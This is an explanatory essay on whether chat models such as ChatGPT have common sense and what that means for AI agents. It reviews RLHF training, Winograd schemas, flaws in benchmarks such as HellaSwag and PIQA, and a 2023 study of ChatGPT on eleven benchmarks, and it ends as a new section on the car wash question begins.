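# What common sense in ChatGPT and later chat models shows about AI agents

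## ChatGPT, common sense and agents

ChatGPT is a chat model, which is a language model trained to answer a user's messages in conversation. OpenAI, an American AI company, released it on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, and it drew more than a million users in less than a week, according to AIwire's *OpenAI’s New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022). Many of its answers to everyday questions were sensible. Earlier AI programs had been notorious for lacking common sense, so many people took these answers as a sign that agents, AI systems that plan and act on a person's behalf, had come closer. That inference is not straightforward, because advising someone about a cancelled flight is a different job from getting them onto another plane.

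### What OpenAI released

ChatGPT began as a model in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022. The first and largest part of such training is pretraining. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) describes its simple objective, which is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, mostly from the web. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and sends the error back through the network to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Repeating this over a massive amount of text produces a system that can plausibly continue almost any passage. It also stores in the parameters a good deal of the information about the world that the text contains, from the name of the first man on the moon to the taste of lemon.

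A system that continues text plausibly needs more training to become a good conversational partner. OpenAI (2022) described two further stages in its release post. In the first, human trainers wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with the help of model-written suggestions. OpenAI mixed these with the data behind InstructGPT, an earlier model for following instructions, and trained the GPT-3.5 model to imitate the result. In the second stage, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked a model-written message at random, sampled several alternatives, and had trainers rank them from best to worst. It used the rankings to build a reward model, a second network that gives a reply a score meant to match the trainers' preferences. OpenAI then used an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization to adjust the chat model so that its replies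 scored higher, and repeated the process several times. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The trainers ranked replies by which looked better, so their rankings did not directly show what would happen to someone who followed the advice. OpenAI acknowledged something close to this when it listed the model's limits. It said that there was "no source of truth" during the reinforcement learning, and that the model sometimes wrote plausible-sounding answers that were wrong. It also reported that the model could claim not to know an answer but then answer correctly when the question was slightly reworded, and that its models usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant when they should have asked.

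At release, ChatGPT had no tools for searching the web, running programs, opening files or sending email, and it carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. MIT Technology Review (2022) reported on the day of release that it would not try to answer questions about events after 2021. A sample conversation in OpenAI's own post illustrates the lack of tools. A user pastes in faulty code, and ChatGPT sensibly asks for more context, then suggests that the code never closes a channel (a conduit between parts of the program), although the pasted code contains an instruction to close it. ChatGPT could not run the code to check, as a programmer would, so it could only ask the user what happened when the code ran.

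### Common sense

AI researchers have not settled on a definition of common sense. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024) compared the definitions in theoretical works, surveys and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and found no systematic, comprehensive list of defining features. Some of the disagreement is about which knowledge counts. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who has worked on the subject for decades, excludes book learning and what schools explicitly teach, while the makers of CommonsenseQA, a 2019 benchmark, include scientific facts among the things people draw on when they answer questions.

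The core of common sense is less controversial. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018), written for the American defence research agency DARPA, divides it into an understanding of how physical things behave, an understanding of people's motives and behaviour, and the common facts that an average adult knows. All three involve time and events. For example, an adult knows that a dropped glass breaks after it falls, and that the person who dropped it may be embarrassed. Most of this goes unsaid because everyone already knows it, so it is awkward to collect and write down for a machine.

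Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, define common sense as the ability to use ordinary knowledge from experience effectively to reach ordinary practical goals. Someone who tells a friend to "use a little common sense" wants her to let what she already knows affect what she does next, without anyone listing the relevant facts for her. So common sense here means both the everyday knowledge of things, people and events that adults take for granted and the ability to apply it unprompted.

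Another example from OpenAI's release post shows both book learning and common sense. The user asked for an account of Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote a cheerful paragraph about how excited he was to be there. Without being asked whether the story was possible, ChatGPT replied that Columbus died in 1506 and so could not have come, then offered to imagine the visit anyway. It needed book learning to give the date and common sense to recognize that a man who died in 1506 could not travel in 2015.

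AI researchers had long wanted this from machines. John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), first presented at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, made it a research goal when the field was a few years old. McCarthy proposed a program called the "advice taker", which he and Minsky described in an MIT progress report as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. A person could give the machine facts as well as commands, and McCarthy hoped that it could use formal logic to work out from the facts what to do.

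Many areas of AI turned out to need common sense. *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) collects examples. Someone who reads that a cook pushed a pin into a carrot, and that "it had a hole" afterwards, never considers that the pin might have the hole. A robot waiter that finds a dead cockroach in the glass should not pour the wine, and a cleaning robot that meets a cat should not sweep it up or put it away on a shelf. A programmer could write a rule for each of these cases, but there are a few other common ones and an enormous number of very rare ones, a pattern researchers call the long tail. Systems built for one specialty tend to fail on problems just outside it. This hardly matters for a chess program, which only has to deal with the board, but a self-driving car shares the road with dogs, weather and other drivers, and nobody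 can list in advance everything that might happen.

Researchers tried writing the knowledge down. Cyc, the best-known attempt, had run for 35 years when Gunning described it, and by 2019 it held millions of pieces of knowledge and more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules. Gunning judged that it had not become a generally useful commonsense service, mainly because its precisely defined symbols never quite matched the looser concepts people use. Other researchers gathered knowledge from text automatically. A program called NELL, which had been reading the web continuously since 2010, had accumulated 120 million beliefs with confidence scores, but it could do little with them beyond looking up simple answers.

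Statistics of word use offered a third way, and Davis and Marcus gave an example of its weakness. In June 2015 Google Translate rendered "The electrician is working" into German correctly, with the verb for labouring. When they lengthened the sentence to say that the electrician had come to fix the telephone, the translation said he was functioning properly, as a device does. The program relied on which words tend to appear near each other, which substituted for common sense only until a few extra words separated them. Translation software has changed a great deal since, but the same worry applies to ChatGPT. It also learned from patterns in text, though from far more of them and with a far more powerful network, so a sensible answer could reflect either a usable grasp of the situation or a better substitute for one.

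Many researchers were already pessimistic about common sense in AI when ChatGPT appeared. Gunning called its absence "perhaps the most significant barrier" between narrow AI applications and more general, human-like systems. Brachman and Levesque wrote that arguably no AI system with a serious amount of common sense had ever emerged. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) judged the logic-based tradition that McCarthy began in the same way, then raised the open question of whether systems such as ChatGPT have common sense and to what degree.

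### From a conversation to an agent

An agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing, choosing an action, and seeing what the action did. It receives an observation o₁ and takes an action a₁, then receives o₂ and takes a₂, and so on until it reaches the goal or stops. Each choice can draw on the whole sequence so far. Importantly, o₂ depends partly on a₁, so the agent has to deal with the results of its earlier choices, including the bad ones.

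Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's evening flight to Lisbon, where she has a wedding to attend at noon the next day. A chat model of the 2022 kind tells her to check the airline's app for automatic rebooking, ask about partner airlines, consider flying to Porto and taking a train, and keep her receipts. This is good advice, but she has to carry it out herself. She opens the app, finds that the one remaining seat has a 25-minute connection in Frankfurt, and perhaps returns to the chat to ask whether that is enough. The traveller runs the loop in this exchange, because the model receives only what she types and cannot change her booking.

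A model of the same kind can also run inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold gives the model the goal ("rebook me") and the airline's email. This time the model outputs a request to search for flights, in a format that the software can execute. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. The model selects a morning flight and the scaffold tries to reserve it, but the airline's site returns an error because someone else has taken the seat. The model receives that error as its next observation and has to produce another action. The loop ends when a confirmation arrives or when the model hands the problem back to the traveller.

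An agent needs common sense at nearly every step when changing a flight, without being prompted to use it. A flight that lands at one in the afternoon satisfies the traveller's instruction but makes her miss the wedding. The agent should keep the old booking until the new one is certain, and if the only seat left costs €900, it should check with her before buying. A chat model might answer correctly if she asked about each of these points, but the agent has to raise them itself. When it fails to, the result is a charge on her card rather than just a bad answer.

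Brachman and Levesque made much the same distinction before ChatGPT existed. They described many commonsense systems as "fact calculators" because a person enters some facts and gets back an inference, while only that person keeps track of the goals and the history of the situation. In their view, such a system uses commonsense knowledge without acting commonsensically. They also suggested that much of daily life is routine, and that people use common sense when something unusual interrupts it, to explain the surprise quickly or find a next step. If that fails, people turn to slower analysis. The vanished seat is such an interruption. A chat model that only answers questions rarely encounters one, because the user has usually already noticed the problem and described it.

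### Formal and functional competence

Fluent answers suggested an agent because people infer a mind from good language, which Mahowald and colleagues attribute to a habit that works well between people. Nearly every coherent sentence anyone has ever heard came from a person with knowledge, reasons and goals. Applied to machines, the habit becomes the assumption that whatever is good at language must be good at thought. People made this assumption even about Eliza, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s.

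"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" distinguishes formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is getting the language right, such as knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are", not "is", or that "a beautiful five days in New York" is good English although "a days" is not. Functional competence is using language to get things done in the world. It draws on four groups of abilities that aren't specific to language: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a changing situation, and understanding other people. Common sense is part of functional competence, and so is nearly everything the rebooking agent needs.

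They base the distinction on evidence from the human brain. Scans show a network of regions that responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or think about what someone else believes. People with global aphasia, who have lost almost all language, can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect. This evidence suggests that language and thought are separable in humans, and that a machine might have much of one and little of the other. Mahowald and colleagues judged that the language models of the time were close to human level in the form of English but inconsistent in using it. Everyday knowledge was one of the inconsistent areas, partly because, as Gunning had said, people seldom write down what everyone knows. They didn't rule out functional competence, since text carries a great deal of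 information about the world and a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of it. But they thought models would probably do better with separate mechanisms for language and thought, which developers could build in or which might emerge during training.

Whether such a separation has emerged is something one can check. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, examined the internals of five models on ten tasks. Five tasks were formal, such as choosing the right verb after "The keys on the cabinet" or forming the plural of an invented noun. Five were functional, such as remembering which object is in which box or naming a country's capital. For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the network's wiring that suffices to do it. To test a candidate, they ran the model on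 the normal prompt while feeding every connection outside the circuit the signals from an altered prompt ("The key on the cabinet"). If the model still favoured "are", the circuit was carrying the behaviour. The score for this is

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

where m is the intact model's performance on the task, m_∅ its performance when all the signals come from the altered prompt, and m_C its performance when only the circuit gets the normal ones. A score of 1 means that the circuit accounts for the whole effect. They kept the smallest circuit that reached 0.85, typically a few per cent of the network's connections or less.

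They then compared the circuits in two ways, with different results. One comparison measured physical overlap, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The formal circuits overlapped very little, though they should overlap heavily if models had a single language region like the brain's. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. The other comparison tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task, and it did show a division between formal and functional tasks. The median score was 0.11 among formal tasks and 0.14 among functional ones, but only 0.01 and 0.05 between the two groups, depending on the direction. All of these scores are low, but when Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by score, the formal tasks all fell together,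 apart from the functional ones. The grouping was clearer when they repeated the analysis on whole components and on single neurons.

The separation is therefore partial. The models have no single module for grammar, but the mechanisms for one grammatical task can substitute for those of another somewhat better than for those used to track objects or recall facts. The models were small, with two to eight billion parameters, and had not gone through chat training. Hanna and colleagues expect similar results for chat-trained models but did not test any. The functional tasks were one-word completions, which are far simpler than rebooking a flight. The study is therefore much better evidence of how the two abilities are arranged inside a model than of how far functional ability extends. Hanna and colleagues noted that intensive training after pretraining had markedly improved recent models' reasoning,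 but that a clear gap between form and function remained.

### The argument from answers to agents

The step that many people took from ChatGPT to agents can be set out as an argument with four premises.

1. Chat models answer everyday questions well.
2. Such answers show common sense.
3. Acting in open settings needs common sense.
4. Developers can add to a chat model whatever else an agent needs.

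Commonsense benchmarks are designed to measure premise 1. Premise 2 interprets the results, and that interpretation depends on the distinctions above. A right answer could come from a remembered phrase, from word statistics like those in the electrician example, or from knowledge that the model can apply to new cases. Even in the last case, answering a question falls short of what Brachman and Levesque require, which is that the knowledge come into play at the right moment without anyone asking for it.

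Most people who have worked on common sense support premise 3. Brachman and Levesque believe that nobody should deploy a supposedly autonomous system without common sense. The word "open" in the premise matters because a program that moves passengers to the next flight by fixed rules needs no common sense so long as the rules cover the case. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, an essay from around the end of 2024, Davis and Marcus accepted premise 3 but disagreed with the enthusiasts about premise 2. They held that chat models do not have robust common sense, whatever their answers look like, and predicted that agents would not work well until there was major progress on it. In one of their examples, from a test of agents on office work, an agent had to write its responses to a file called "answer.docx". It wrote plain text into the file, though any office worker would have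 inferred from the name that a Word document was wanted.

Premise 4 is about engineering. Some of the additions are software, such as a search tool, a store of notes, or the loop itself. Mahowald and colleagues describe developers already coupling language models to calculators and planners. Other things an agent needs are harder to imagine adding as separate parts. Brachman and Levesque ask how an agent decides which piece of knowledge to consult next, when to try again, and when to give up and do something different. They leave open whether a machine could learn such control or its designers would have to build it in.

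The modest conclusion is that chat models were a step toward agents because they supplied something that earlier attempts had lacked and that others could build on. This could be true even if premise 2 is false, because a model that only turns loose instructions into well-formed requests to other software would still be useful to anyone building an agent. The strong conclusion is that agents built on chat models will act reliably. Some common sense isn't enough for that, because the model has to apply it unprompted, in rare cases as well as common ones, and the added parts have to keep working together throughout a task, every time.

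## How common sense is tested and what ChatGPT scored

The claim that chat models answer everyday questions well looks the easiest of the four premises to check, because a researcher can give a model a few thousand such questions and count the right answers. Writing the questions is the hard part, because each one has to be easy for a person with ordinary knowledge and difficult for a program that has only learned which words go together.

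### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed a test that asks what the pronoun refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." Readers know that "it" is the trophy. If "large" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase instead. Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. In that example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in the second version, because "they" advocated violence.

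Levesque meant the changed word to prevent programs from answering by word association. The rest of the sentence stays the same, so any clue in it points to the same noun in both versions and is wrong in one of them. For instance, a program that always picks the most recent noun gets exactly one sentence of each pair right. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain the procedure, which two of them had designed with Levesque. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what the pronoun refers to. Guessing scores 50%, and people should score close to 100%.

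The changed word could still give away the answer by itself, so Levesque excluded schemas in which it did. In one of these, women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, or carcinogenic. Pills can't be pregnant, so a program could answer correctly without understanding the situation. He also excluded a schema in which a racecar zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. The trophy schema has neither problem. Trophies and suitcases can both be large, and a program seemed to need some knowledge of fitting things into containers.

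Both sentences also had to sound natural, which made schemas slow to write. Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour. Some promising ones didn't work, such as "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish," because people call mistakes foolish much more often than they call books foolish. Researchers usually report scores on a set of 273 sentences.

For several years, machines seemed far from passing the test. Six systems entered its only competition, in 2016, and the best scored 58% on a preliminary round of pronoun questions. In May 2019 a system scored 72.5% on the 273 sentences, and in November another scored 90.1%. Both were pretrained language models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on similar pronoun questions. People scored 92.1% on 143 of the schemas in one study and 86.5% on the whole set in another, so machines were about level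 with them by the end of 2019. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 88.3% without any fine-tuning.

The designers did not conclude that machines now had common sense. They attributed the scores partly to flaws in the test. In 37 of the 273 sentences, simple word patterns are enough to find the answer. One is about Joe, who has sold his house and bought a new one, and "will be moving out of it on Thursday." In 2021 a Google search reported 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and two for "moving out of his new house". Kocijan and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Elazar and co-workers, who corrected for lenient scoring, leftover clues and overlap with the training data, and found that the scores of existing models dropped significantly.

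Something that won't fit in a container won't fit in a smaller one, whether it's a trophy, a picture on a page or a quart of milk. A person who knows this can use it to read a sentence, load a van or write a program for a robot that loads vans, but a model fine-tuned on pronoun questions may only be able to use it on pronoun questions. Models that chose the right noun often failed to pick out the right explanation for the choice. The test's designers had assumed that because people use common sense to resolve these pronouns, a machine would have to as well, and they came to see this as a mistake. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis about it in an email in February 2011, predicting that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without making progress on understanding.

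Their objection is strongest against the fine-tuned systems. GPT-3 did nearly as well without fine-tuning, which is harder to explain as a trick, and Elazar's study did not cover models of that kind. However, GPT-3 was trained on web text, the schemas had been online for years by then, and hundreds of articles quote the trophy sentence. Kocijan and colleagues accept that very large models learn enough about language to resolve such pronouns, but doubt that this is even progress toward reliable common sense. They add that abilities like ChatGPT's, even if consistent, don't prove that artificially intelligent agents exist.

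### Pillows, teachers and cats

Other researchers wanted tests that were larger and covered more of everyday life. Davis's collection of commonsense benchmarks had reached 157 by the time of *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Many of the best-known ones are multiple choice.

PIQA, short for Physical Interaction: Question Answering, has about 21,000 questions on how to do things with ordinary objects. One of them is "How to make outdoor pillow?" The options are to blow into a tin can and tie it with a rubber band, or to do the same with a trash bag, which is the correct answer.

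Social IQA tests common sense about people. In one example, the model is given the sentence "Taylor taught math in the schools after studying to be a teacher" and must choose what Taylor needs to do before this. The correct answer is to get a certificate, and the wrong answers are to teach small children and to work in a school.

Each HellaSwag question describes an event, and the task is to pick what happens next from four endings. One question starts with "We see a chair with a pillow on it", and all four endings begin with a man holding a cat. He then does curling, "starts hitting objects on an item", wraps a box, or, in the correct ending, sits down on the chair.

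A researcher can give a model such a question in two ways. One is to show it all the options and have it write the letter or number of its choice. The other is to attach each option to the question in turn and calculate how probable the model finds the text. A common score for this is the mean log-likelihood,

L = (1/n) Σ log P(yₜ | everything before yₜ)

where y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the text and P is the probability that the model gives each one. The option with the highest L counts as the model's answer. The two methods can give quite different results. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, tested the open model Qwen 2.5, in its version with 32 billion parameters, on HellaSwag. It scored 84% by likelihood and 92% when it saw all the options and wrote down a number.

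### How a high score can mislead

The phrase "hitting objects on an item" is a clue that the ending is wrong, even to someone who has not read the question, because no person would describe a scene that way. A language model wrote it, as with every wrong ending in HellaSwag, and questions made this way have contained such clues before.

HellaSwag replaced an earlier test called SWAG, on which people scored 88%. BERT, a language model from 2018, soon passed 86%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that BERT had mostly learned to tell human writing from machine writing. When they trained and tested it on the endings alone, with no description of what had happened before, it still scored 74.8%, while guessing would give 25%. When they kept the description but scrambled the words in each ending, its score fell by less than ten points. With both changes, it scored 60.4%.

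HellaSwag used a better generator and a procedure called adversarial filtering. A language model writes many possible endings for each description. A second model, BERT, trains on one part of the data to tell the real endings from the generated ones. The program then replaces the generated endings in the other part that BERT easily identifies, divides the data again at random, and repeats the process until BERT no longer finds any easy to identify. Finally, people remove any generated endings that sound realistic. BERT scored 47.3% on the finished test, and people scored 95.6%. The human figure is a majority vote of five crowd workers per question, so it is probably higher than one person would get alone.

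The filtering removed only the clues that BERT could find in 2019. Chizhov and colleagues repeated the endings-only experiment with ten newer models, and on average 68% of the models' choices stayed the same when the question was removed. That figure includes choices that were wrong both times. In their results, Qwen 2.5's accuracy fell from 92% to about 70% without the question, and that of OLMo 2, another open model of the same size, fell from 86% to 50%. So the question matters, but a model can score at least twice what guessing would give without it. All ten models got the same 18% of the questions right from the endings alone.

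PIQA has the same weakness. Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, scored 86.4% on it normally and 77.1% from the options alone, where guessing gives 50%. Some wrong options can be ruled out without the question because they make little sense for any purpose, such as blowing into a tin can and tying it with a rubber band. WinoGrande, an enlarged Winograd test with about 44,000 sentences from crowd workers, does better here because its options are single words. Gemma dropped to chance without the sentence, but it reached only 58.9% with it. WinoGrande also has flawed items. One asks whether a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths because the tables or the tablecloths "were square", when the sentence has already described the tablecloths as square.

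A model may also have seen the test during training. Text from the web can include the questions, with or without their answers, and nobody outside the company can check a closed model's training data. Six sentences in a popular training set for pronoun questions also appear, nearly unchanged, in the Winograd test. Chizhov and colleagues looked for this problem in HellaSwag and found that it was not the main explanation for their result. If the models had memorised the answers, the choices that stayed the same when the question was removed should have been mostly right, but many were wrong. They could not rule out memorisation in closed models.

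The tests themselves also contain mistakes. Davis surveyed more than 100 commonsense benchmarks in 2023 and, according to Chizhov and colleagues, found problems with quality throughout. In the same year, Edwin Chen checked 300 HellaSwag items and estimated that 36% contained errors. Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to check all 10,042 items in the public validation set, which researchers commonly use as the test. It found bad grammar or typos in 30.9% of the questions, in 24.1% of the right answers, and in at least one wrong answer for 68.6% of the items. It also flagged a wrong answer as nonsense in 85.1% of the items, but that figure is uncertain because two people who checked 100 of the items agreed with each other about nonsense only 40% of the time.

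Gemini's answer differed from the key on 1.1% of the items, and it marked more than one option as right on 8.0%. One item, under the heading "Roof shingle removal", has a man sitting on a roof. He could be "ripping level tiles off" or he could start "pulling up roofing on a roof", and it is hard to see why either would be wrong. Errors like these usually make a good model's score too low. The human checkers agreed very little about which extra options were acceptable, so the 8% is rough. If it is about right, a flawless test-taker would lose about 4 percentage points by guessing between two good answers and about 1 to wrong keys, and would score about 95%. Differences between models near that level are weak evidence of differences in common sense.

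Even a question with no errors gives the model a lot of help. The pillow question offers a tin can and a trash bag, and the contrast suggests that hardness is the relevant property. A camper who needs a pillow has to think of the bag herself, and an agent rebooking a cancelled flight gets no such hints either. Tests that don't supply the options were rare. Kocijan and colleagues found no benchmark with free-form answers among the 56 other text-based benchmarks in Davis's collection.

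*PIQA* (2019) warns that future researchers might match human scores by collecting similar questions and fine-tuning heavily on them, and calls this "not the point". In the paper's view, knowledge of the physical world should come from interacting with it.

### ChatGPT on eleven benchmarks

In *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on the same questions from eleven of these datasets. They drew 100 questions at random from each, except ProtoQA, which had only 52 available. GPT-3 got four worked examples with each question because it performed poorly without them, and the other two models got none. The human scores come from earlier studies that didn't use these samples. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

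| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | General | 38 | 81 | 74 | 88.9 |
| OpenBookQA | General | 22 | 65 | 73 | 89.3 |
| Winograd schemas | General | 46 | 78 | 78 | 92.1 |
| PIQA | Physical | 48 | 77 | 78 | 94.5 |
| Social IQA | Social | 36 | 71 | 62 | 86.9 |
| ARC (easy set) | Science | 27 | 88 | 94 | – |
| QASC | Science | 25 | 75 | 74 | 93.0 |
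| HellaSwag | Events | 19 | 61 | 67 | 95.7 |
| NumerSense | Numbers | 45 | 63 | 79 | 89.7 |
| ProtoQA | Typical examples | 67.3 | 84.6 | 94.2 | – |
| MC-TACO | Time | 20 | 53 | 52 | 75.8 |

ChatGPT scored 94% on ARC, which consists of science questions, such as which of four technologies is the most recent. Davis would not count much of this as common sense, since schools teach it. ChatGPT did worst on MC-TACO, where the task is to select every reasonable answer to a question about time, such as when Einstein got home after touring a film studio. People also find MC-TACO difficult, and the gap between their scores and ChatGPT's is about the same as on Social IQA. Bian and colleagues suggest that textbooks explain climate, but few texts mention that students dislike big exams.

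The size of the jump from GPT-3 is misleading. GPT-3 scored about as well as guessing on six of the benchmarks, including 46% on the Winograd schemas, but the same model family had scored 88.3% on the full set of schemas under a different procedure. GPT-3 seems to have had much of the relevant knowledge but to have been bad at multiple-choice tests. Bian and colleagues attribute the improvement to instruction training and human feedback, which they think helped the models use their common sense. That may be partly true, but the same training also taught the models to answer the question asked, and these scores can't separate the two effects.

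On Social IQA, ChatGPT got 62 of 100 questions right, but in 13 it declined to choose, with replies such as "Based on the information given, it is not possible to determine". Bian and colleagues counted these as errors. Without them, ChatGPT would have scored 62 out of 87, or 71%, the same as InstructGPT. Neither way of counting is obviously correct. The instructions were to choose the most suitable answer, and people who took the test did. But Social IQA questions leave out a lot of context, and an assistant that admits it doesn't know why someone did something may be more useful than one that always guesses, though a multiple-choice test can't give it credit for that.

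How much weight can 100 questions bear? The margin of error at the usual 95% level is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For 78% on 100 questions this is about 8 points either way, and for 52% it is about 10. Most of the gaps between ChatGPT and people are larger than this, so ChatGPT really was behind. The gaps between ChatGPT and InstructGPT mostly could be luck. Their nine-point difference on Social IQA had a p-value of 0.179, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap of that size nearly one time in five. Only NumerSense, where ChatGPT led by 16 points, clearly stands out.

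### What ChatGPT thought it needed to know

Bian and colleagues then tested whether ChatGPT could identify the knowledge needed to answer a question. They asked it about 20 questions from each dataset, where possible ten that it had got right and ten that it had got wrong. ChatGPT listed 855 pieces of knowledge, about four per question, and human annotators judged each one.

For the outdoor pillow, ChatGPT listed five things:

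1. what an outdoor pillow is
2. how to make an outdoor pillow
3. the materials for making one
4. how to inflate a container such as a tin can or trash bag
5. how to tie a rubber band

The annotators accepted the first and third. They rejected the second because it just repeats the question, and the last two because they apply equally to the can and the bag. They then added that a tin can is hard while a trash bag is soft, and that people like soft pillows, both of which ChatGPT had missed.

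Precision is the share of ChatGPT's list that was useful, here 2/5. Recall is the share of the necessary knowledge that appeared in the list, here 2/4, because the annotators ended up with four necessary items. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44

Even a score of 44% may overstate ChatGPT's knowledge in this case. The two missing facts are the ones needed to answer the question, because someone who knew only the two accepted items would have no reason to prefer the bag.

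Across all the datasets, ChatGPT usually mentioned most of the relevant knowledge (average recall was 84.4%) but mixed it with a lot that was irrelevant (average precision was 55.9%). Its F1 scores were lowest for MC-TACO and Social IQA, at about 47% and 48%, and highest for the science questions in QASC, at 76%. They were also lower on questions it had answered wrongly, and on Social IQA they were 63% for right answers and 32% for wrong ones. ChatGPT tended to answer better on datasets where it identified the relevant knowledge better, with a correlation of 0.77. However, there are only eleven datasets, and the annotators knew what the questions were meant to test. Bian and colleagues admit that even people find it hard to say which everyday facts a question requires.

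ChatGPT did much better when the researchers asked directly about each piece of knowledge, as in "Do you have an understanding of what an outdoor pillow is?" The annotators judged 82.7% of its descriptions correct on average. Its lowest score was again on Social IQA, at 54.9%. On MC-TACO, ChatGPT described the relevant facts about time correctly in 86.3% of cases but got only 52% of the questions right. It could apparently recall the facts when asked for them but still fail to use them to answer a question, which is known as an elicitation failure.

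Bian and colleagues tried to improve ChatGPT's answers by adding its own descriptions of the relevant knowledge to the prompt and asking the 220 questions again. Of the 99 wrong answers, 28 became right, but 24 of the 121 right answers became wrong, for a net gain of four. ChatGPT got five more questions right on OpenBookQA. On Social IQA, where the descriptions were often false, it lost five right answers and gained one. Some of these changes might have happened anyway, since ChatGPT can answer the same question differently on a second try.

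ChatGPT's answer to the pillow question was still wrong the second time, though that verdict is a little harsh. Both times, ChatGPT replied that neither option was any good, because an inflated trash bag would go flat and be uncomfortable, and recommended weather-resistant fabric with foam or stuffing. This is better advice than the official answer for someone who wants a patio pillow, but it fails as a response to a question with two options. The annotators also marked ChatGPT's description of the pillow as incorrect, partly because it doubted that the bag would last. So at least some of what the study counts as missing common sense is a disagreement about what kind of question was being asked.

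In a last test, the researchers gave ChatGPT explanations that people had written for CommonsenseQA. With one collection of explanations, ChatGPT corrected four of ten wrong answers. With a more detailed collection, it corrected eight of ten but changed one right answer to a wrong one. Bian and colleagues considered this a poor result because ChatGPT still made mistakes when given the relevant facts. For example, one question asked what would *not* be true of a basketball that had a hole in it but kept its shape. The explanation said that air cannot stay in an object with a hole, but ChatGPT missed the "not" and chose "punctured" instead of "full of air". Still, correcting eight of ten errors is a large improvement, even on so few questions, and suggests that ChatGPT could often use a relevant fact once somebody else had picked it out. However, people wrote the explanations to justify the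 right answer, so some of them may have nearly revealed it.

### The benchmarks since ChatGPT

The study tested ChatGPT in early 2023, and much smaller models have since scored higher. Qwen 2.5 scored 92% on HellaSwag, compared with ChatGPT's 67%, and Gemma 3 scored 86.4% on PIQA, compared with ChatGPT's 78%. The comparison is loose because the newer models took the full tests while ChatGPT answered samples of 100 questions, but the 25-point gap on HellaSwag is far too large to be explained by sampling. The strongest models of 2026 are well ahead of both of these models, and a test on which the highest achievable score is probably around 95% is of little use for measuring them.

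Developers still use these tests. HellaSwag appeared in the technical reports for GPT-4 and Qwen 2.5, and more recently in those for smaller open models such as Gemma 3 and OLMo 3. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) lists CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag and PIQA in its review of commonsense reasoning benchmarks, and all three are older than ChatGPT. PIQA's 2025 successor, Global PIQA, covers more than 100 languages. Its English questions have far fewer grammatical errors than PIQA's, but Gemma could still answer 79.7% of them from the options alone. Chizhov and colleagues think HellaSwag is still useful to developers in combination with other tests, but they would not use it to decide which model has the most common sense.

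So the first premise is now fairly secure if it means that chat models can pick the sensible option from a short list. Kocijan and colleagues doubted that any set of short questions could test more than that. They suggested asking a system open questions about a long document, or having it carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. They accepted that both would be harder to mark. Other researchers have kept the questions short but left out the deciding fact, as in a question many people tried on chat models about a trip to a car wash.

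## Requirements that a question leaves unsaid

In February 2026 a Mastodon user named Kévin told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four told him to walk. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) lists them as Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. The post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and within weeks people were running experiments with the question.

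The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. To answer correctly, a model has to infer that the user wants a clean car, not just to arrive, and that the car must therefore come along, since it is presumably at home with its owner. The model also has to give this more weight than the distance, which is the only fact about the trip in the question and would decide the matter on most errands. None of this takes special knowledge, but nothing in the question draws attention to where the car is, whereas the options in PIQA's pillow question hinted at what mattered.

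### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

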